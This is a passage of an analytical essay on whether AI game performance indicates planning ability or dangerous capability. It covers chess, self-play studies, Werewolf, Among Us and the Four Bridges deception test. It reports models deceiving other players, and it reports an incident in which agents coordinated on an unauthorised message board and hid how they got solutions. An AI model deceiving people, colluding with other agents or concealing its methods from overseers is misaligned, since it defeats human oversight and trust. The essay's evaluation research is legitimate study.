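The stronger players generally have higher test scores, but the training that improved play more improved test scores less. Self-play at the three games raised the share of series won by 6.8 points and the test average by 1.9. Self-play at GameSmith's games raised the share of series won by 2.8 points and the test average by 2.4.

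The clearest mismatch between game results and test scores is in games played on a grid, which should exercise spatial reasoning. After imitation, the model trained on GameSmith's games won 36.8% of these series and the model trained on three games won 12.8%, yet their scores on spatial tests were nearly equal, at 78.4 and 78.8. Some of the difference in play came from basic competence, since even after self-play the model trained on three games lost a quarter of its grid games by choosing an occupied square or writing for too long.

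In a much larger comparison, *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that can interpret images on 1,000 visual puzzles from simple games and 400 tasks based on real photographs and videos, such as following furniture assembly. The correlation between the two scores was 0.935, which seems to show a very close link.

This is a correlation across systems, and it has the same weakness as comparing language models released years apart. The models range from ones with two billion parameters to the leading commercial ones, and a large model beats a tiny one at nearly everything. Among the strongest models, the one that is better at the game puzzles can be worse at the real tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on all four types of game puzzle, by as much as 25 points, but averages 59.5 on the real tasks, slightly below Gemini's 61.3.

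The same team tested transfer more directly, without training, by giving four models one solved game puzzle in the prompt before each real task. Average accuracy fell by 1.34 points. Accuracy rose by 4.89 points on tasks that involved satisfying several constraints, mostly because one model's score rose from 24% to 40%. On tasks that depended on noticing fine visual detail, it fell by 4.92 points.

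If the four types of task count equally, scores on the other two, spatial reasoning and sequential planning, must have fallen by an average of nearly 3 points. The team chose the examples at random and included only the final answers, so the models had no reasoning to copy. The result shows that an unrelated game example is a poor prompt, a much weaker finding than showing that training had failed.

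### How close the tests came to planning

Most of these studies tested models on mathematics, general knowledge and short logic puzzles. Each question states what to find and has an answer that a program can check. SPIRAL's models practised negotiating, but none of its eight reasoning tests involved negotiation. In ViGaL, another such study, training on visual arcade games improved answers to questions about images, including mathematical diagrams.

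A few tests came closer to planning. The first version of lmgame-Bench reported that training on Tetris or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, improved performance at other games, at formal planning problems and at WebShop, where a model has to find and buy a suitable product in a simulated online shop. The model has to choose searches, compare results and decide when to stop, so WebShop gives better evidence of planning than a mathematics score does. But the shop still has a fixed set of actions and automatic scoring.

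Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested their game-trained model on SWE-bench, a benchmark that measures how well models fix bugs in real software. A fix can take many steps, and the model has to find the relevant files itself. They called the change in the model's score inconclusive.

None of the studies used a task in which the model also had to work out its goal. Earthborne Rangers, the card game in which players have to discover their objectives, would be a reasonable next test. To separate the effect of games from that of practice at reasoning, researchers would need to compare a game-trained model with one given the same amount of training on ordinary problems.

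## Game results as evidence of dangerous capability

Safety researchers worry about planning because a system that plans well might do serious damage, for example by running a long cyberattack or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Anyone who treats a game result as a warning of such damage infers first that a system strong at the game is good at planning in general, and then that a system good at planning could cause serious harm.

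### What each inference needs

To infer general planning ability from game results, a researcher needs evidence that, among systems of similar age, those with higher game scores also score higher on open-ended tasks, or that a system plans better after training on games than after the same amount of other training. Neither kind of evidence is strong so far. Among language models released in 2026, chess ratings had no consistent link with general ability, and most experiments that trained systems on games tested them on mathematics and short puzzles.

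How much better planning would increase the danger from AI depends on what currently limits attackers. Breaking into a company's network takes knowledge of how software fails, and growing a pathogen takes laboratory skill. If attackers already have good plans but can't carry out one of the steps, a better planner adds little. Even a system capable of an attack won't attempt one unless a person directs it to or it has some reason of its own.

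Dangerous skills can lag behind general ability. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is comparable to Claude Fable 5 on many tests, but the blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is weaker at offensive cybersecurity, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. An estimate of its hacking ability based on its general ability would have been too high.

Two imperfect links also make a weak chain. Suppose game strength has a correlation of a with planning ability, and planning ability has a correlation of b with some dangerous ability. The correlation between the game and the dangerous ability can then lie anywhere between these limits:

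ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.7, the correlation between game strength and the dangerous ability can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, so two fairly strong links don't establish that the two are related at all. If both are 0.9, the lower limit rises to 0.62. Testing for the dangerous ability directly avoids this problem.

### False alarms and missed dangers

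A test for dangerous capability can flag a harmless system or miss a dangerous one. Any test based on chess strength would flag Stockfish, which can only analyse chess positions. An evaluator could avoid this error by excluding chess engines, which are clearly not general systems, and testing only language models.

Using game results to test for dangerous capability would miss some dangers. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, plays chess only at ordinary club strength on the chessbenchllm leaderboard, so a chess test would not flag it as dangerous.

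Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because on the same leaderboard GPT-5.5, from April 2026, ranks far below the much less capable GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023. Any threshold low enough to flag GPT-5.5 would also flag the older model.

How much a test result should change an evaluator's mind depends on how much more often dangerous systems pass the test than harmless ones do. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that 60% of the dangerous models and 40% of the harmless ones play strong chess. Out of 1,000 models, 60 dangerous ones and 360 harmless ones would play strong chess, so strong chess raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 14%. If instead 90% of the dangerous models and only 5% of the harmless ones passed a test of breaking into computers, 90 dangerous models and 45 harmless ones would pass, and a pass would raise the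 probability to 67%.

### Chollet's objection to measuring skill

François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a fixed task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or training the program enough. Deep Blue's way of evaluating positions came partly from grandmasters, and AlphaZero's skill at chess came from 44 million practice games. We can therefore infer little from either program's results about how it would handle something its builders had not prepared it for. ARC Prize still rejects task-specific skill as a measure of intelligence for this reason.

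Chollet proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

and the measure averages over the range. Chollet defined the terms with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a rough illustration, suppose a person with as little built-in chess knowledge as AlphaZero reached its standard after 20,000 games. Counting experience in games, the person would be 2,200 times as efficient, although a match between them would end level.

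One objection is that intelligence is more than quick learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An old engineer may learn slowly and still solve problems that a quick student cannot.

Efficiency is also hard to measure. Nobody outside the company that developed a language model knows what it saw in training, and even its developers would struggle to say how much of that was relevant to a new task. The scores alone don't show whether the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 results during 2026 came from models becoming much better at learning unfamiliar games or from developers training them heavily on that kind of game.

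For judging danger, the more serious difficulty is that skill gained through vast amounts of training does as much damage as any other. An attack that takes down a hospital's computers does the same harm however much training the attacking program needed. Chollet gives a good reason not to infer intelligence from chess, but a program that learns inefficiently, and so has low intelligence by his measure, could still be a capable hacker. Learning efficiency matters for a different danger, that a system will pick up a harmful skill after evaluators have finished testing it.

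### Benchmarks that claim to be general

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) similarly criticized the construct validity of some of the field's best-known tests, meaning how well the tests represent what people claim they measure. The title comes from a Sesame Street story about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but holds an odd assortment of rooms.

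One example is GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that its creators presented as an evaluation of general language understanding. They collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then cut the list largely for practical reasons such as licences and awkward formats. They did not use a theory of understanding to choose the tasks. In January 2021 Microsoft nevertheless called one model's above-human score on the successor test, SuperGLUE, "an important milestone toward general AI".

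Raji and colleagues confine their argument to datasets and say little about games. Part of it does not apply to chess, because opponents adapt and new positions never run out. Construct validity, or whether chess measures planning, is still in question, because researchers chose the game for its clear rules and prestige and not because a theory of planning suggested it. But Raji and colleagues go too far in denying that benchmarks can offer any meaningful measure of general ability. Scores on different language-model tests tend to rise together, even if comparing models released far apart in time exaggerates the effect.

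The same score means different things in different tasks. The machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff notes that 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises, but someone picking mushrooms to eat may want 99%. A chess player who won 5% of games would have a low rating, but even a low success rate can be alarming in cyberattacks, because the attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

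### What games offer an evaluator

The argument for testing AI with games is that other tests have faults. Models can memorise fixed question sets or reach the top score, and results that rely on human judges depend partly on the judges' tastes. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* points out that a game has an unambiguous result. Kelly adds that games get harder as the competition gets stronger, so a game between models doesn't become too easy as they improve.

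Results from many games are more informative than results from one. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* uses about 38,000 matches in 30 text games, with 57 models and some human players. It separately estimates how often a model avoids timeouts and repeated invalid moves, and how often it wins the games it finishes. This would remove some of the ambiguity in chess scores, since a model can lose by formatting its moves badly. The framework can use these estimates to predict performance on other tasks, such as mathematical problems. As with other correlations across systems, the correlation between game skills and performance on other tasks may partly reflect model size.

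Researchers can also learn from games without relying on the score as a measure of ability. The attacks on KataGo exposed a weakness that thousands of ordinary games had not revealed. The possibility of such hidden weaknesses matters to anyone who plans to rely on an AI system for important decisions.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the debate over AlphaGo Zero, also uses chess as an analogy for facing a stronger planner. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, uses the chess engine Stockfish 17 as its example. People can't predict Stockfish's moves unless they play as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it will win. The same should hold for an AI that steers events in the real world. As the AI gets smarter, its actions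 become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

Taken literally, the Elo formula gives a 1500-rated player an expected score of about 1 in 178,000 against an engine rated 3600. The result is therefore almost certain, even when each move is hard to predict because dozens are possible. The rules determine what follows from each move, but no observer can work out all the consequences, so a surprising move from a much stronger player is a sign that the observer has overlooked something.

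The obvious objection to the analogy is that Stockfish's goal and actions are both limited to the chessboard. It does not take over other computers to search more deeply, or stop its owner from closing the program. It shows that a machine can become superhuman at reaching a goal without acquiring any wider ones. The reply is that the analogy concerns competence, not motive. It describes what to expect from a system already steering towards some outcome, and a separate argument is needed to show that AI systems will steer towards outcomes people don't want.

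That reply is fair, but it leaves chess with only a small part in the overall argument. In an older version about Kasparov, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explained that the outcome is predictable because the observer knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve. Similarly, a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but knows the destination. The rules of chess supply the goal, whereas developers can't be sure what goals a language model has picked up in training, so they can predict only that a strong enough system will achieve its goals, whatever they are. Yudkowsky finds this alarming, but chess offers no evidence about what those goals would be.

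Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument also blurs the line between competence and motive. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the same website, says an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, whether or not it feels anything. In that sense, Stockfish wants to checkmate its opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that AIs built to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to want things. Stockfish surpassed every human player without wanting anything beyond the next checkmate, so evidence for this claim has to come from systems that work on long tasks in open settings.

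The prediction also assumes a roughly even start. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AlphaZero's strength at about 3500 Elo and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. By its estimate, AlphaZero would drop to about 1500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably. The Elo formula gives the grandmaster an expected score of 0.997. The estimate is crude, because a handicap is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one, but it raises a good question about starting advantages over AI. People start with control of the power supply, the computers and the law, and the outcome may depend on how much of this they hand over before any contest begins.

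Even in an equal game, the stronger player has weaknesses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has lost material but can't be dislodged. Stockfish recommended a line leading to one of these as good for the side with more material, and its evaluation showed a draw only after the analysts followed the line move by move. Leela does no better on such positions. The stronger player will nearly always win, but the amateurs who beat KataGo showed that people can repeat the exceptions once they know the weakness.

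### Werewolf and other games of deceit

Chess players have no chance to lie, but many of the scenarios that worry safety researchers involve lying. In Game Arena's Werewolf, models play both villagers and secret werewolves, and the villagers try to work out through conversation who the werewolves are. Kelly presents the game as a test of communication and negotiation, and as a safe place to examine how well a model manipulates others and notices manipulation. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the first rankings, and Kelly credits them with spotting players whose votes contradicted their public claims.

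An overall rating mixes these abilities. Suppose one model wins 80% of its games as a villager and 40% as a werewolf, and another has the opposite record. If they play each role equally often, both win 60% of their games, but only the second is a skilled deceiver. Real models differ in this way. The Decoder reported that in earlier Werewolf matches, GPT-5 succeeded in 93% of its manipulation attempts on both the first and second days. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 60% to 44%, but it excelled as a villager.

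The rankings also compare models only with one another, as *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out, so they can't show how well a model would deceive people. That paper instead used a detector on transcripts of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, and found that hidden players were harder to identify when they were language models than when they were humans.

A win at Werewolf or Among Us doesn't show that the winner lied well, or at all. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) notes that earlier work on Werewolf mostly scored wins and losses. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) examined 1,100 games of Among Us, where impostors hide among a ship's crew, and found that models mostly equivocated instead of lying outright. They equivocated more under social pressure, but doing so rarely improved their win rates.

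It is also hard to recognise deceit from the way a model talks. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, compared what ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers said in 150 games that language models played in Chinese. Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty. They also seemed to use more emotional words, but that difference disappeared when the researchers removed one word, *tai* ("too"), from the word list. Wolves know things villagers don't and have a different job in the conversation, so they would talk differently even if everything they said were true. Cui and colleagues did not check which statements were false, and they describe their results as language associated with a role, not as signs of lying.

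*Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which describes training a model to play Werewolf, compares deception in the game to bluffing in poker and calls it "fundamentally different from real-world deception". It also urges that the skill remain confined to games, a warning that would be unnecessary if the skill could not be used elsewhere. The distinction holds for a model's willingness to deceive, but not for its ability. Playing a werewolf well requires lying, so a lie in that role reveals little about whether the model would lie to its user, but it does show that the model can construct a lie other players believe.

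A game can measure willingness to deceive only if players are free to be honest. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four models choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and anyone who enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. A player alone with food gets 2 points, two who share get 1 each, and a larger group gets nothing. One player knows which room is the death room. The instructions state that this knowledge is secret and that players should maximise their score, but they don't tell anyone to deceive.

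If everyone avoids the death room, the best arrangement has two players eating alone and two sharing, for a total of 6 points. If one player enters the death room and the others spread out, the total is 5. The informed player gets 2 points if another player enters and the rest spread out, but expects only 1.5 if everyone stays out and chance decides who shares. It therefore has a small incentive to let another player enter.

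Casey and colleagues counted both misleading others and keeping silent as deception. By this broad definition, the informed player deceived others in 73% of games, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Grok mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent another player to the death room, while the two Claude models usually proposed that room to someone.

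Small changes to the instructions could alter some of these rates greatly. When all the players learned that one of them knew the location, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to 0% and Opus 5's from 100% to 18%, while the rates for Fable 5 and Grok stayed high. A rate that changes this much with one piece of information can't reliably predict how a model will treat a customer. Telling the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal had much less effect, and only Opus 5's rate fell noticeably, to 76%. The models may put little weight on harm to other players, or they may discount a death because it happens in a game. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model might give the consequences more weight in real use.

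They still expect the results to matter outside the game, because many deployed systems also have a goal and know things that others don't. Their best evidence is that two treatments for dishonesty, which other researchers developed on different tests, also reduced deception in a separate version of the game. One adjusts the model's internal numbers as it runs, and the other is additional training. Qwen3.6-27B deceived in 86% of runs without treatment, 0% with the strongest adjustment and 6% with the training. If deception in Four Bridges had nothing in common with dishonesty elsewhere, the treatments would probably not have worked so well. However, this evidence comes from one fairly small model, and the treatments may have made it more likely to share information of any kind.

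MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests a single agent in scripted text adventures and records the harms it commits, including deception. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared results on one of its measures with the models' general capability and found that more capable models tended to behave somewhat worse (the rank correlation was about −0.5, with higher scores meaning safer behavior). But the scores barely differed between models, and a rank correlation ignores the size of differences, so the differences may be too small to matter. Scores this similar are also of little use for warning about a particular model.

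### What evaluators used in 2026

Developers' safety policies define danger by what a system could help people do. No threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July, includes a score at any game. One threshold covers models that would significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher one covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Another covers systems with enough access and capacity for subterfuge to make sabotage leading to a global catastrophe plausible.

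The threshold for automated research comes closest to the way people have used chess ratings. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research had plausibly doubled the rate of progress. In the policy's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. This evidence is also a trend, but in AI generally, so no rate of improvement at chess would meet the threshold.

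Tests of a specific ability give evidence about that ability. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports results on the cyber evaluations ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the reported cyber evaluations, which fits the view that Opus 5 is less skilled at hacking than its general ability suggests. METR also tested the models, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's assessment.

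Evaluators also learn from real incidents. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. METR investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Casey and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and some had tested ways to hide how they obtained their solutions. These agents had not been assigned a deceptive role, as werewolves are in the game Werewolf, so their conduct is more direct evidence of dangerous capability.

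GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such company policies as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Even with direct testing, it can be hard to judge whether a model has crossed a policy's threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Its current policy therefore asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, and does not specify in advance which test results would be sufficient.
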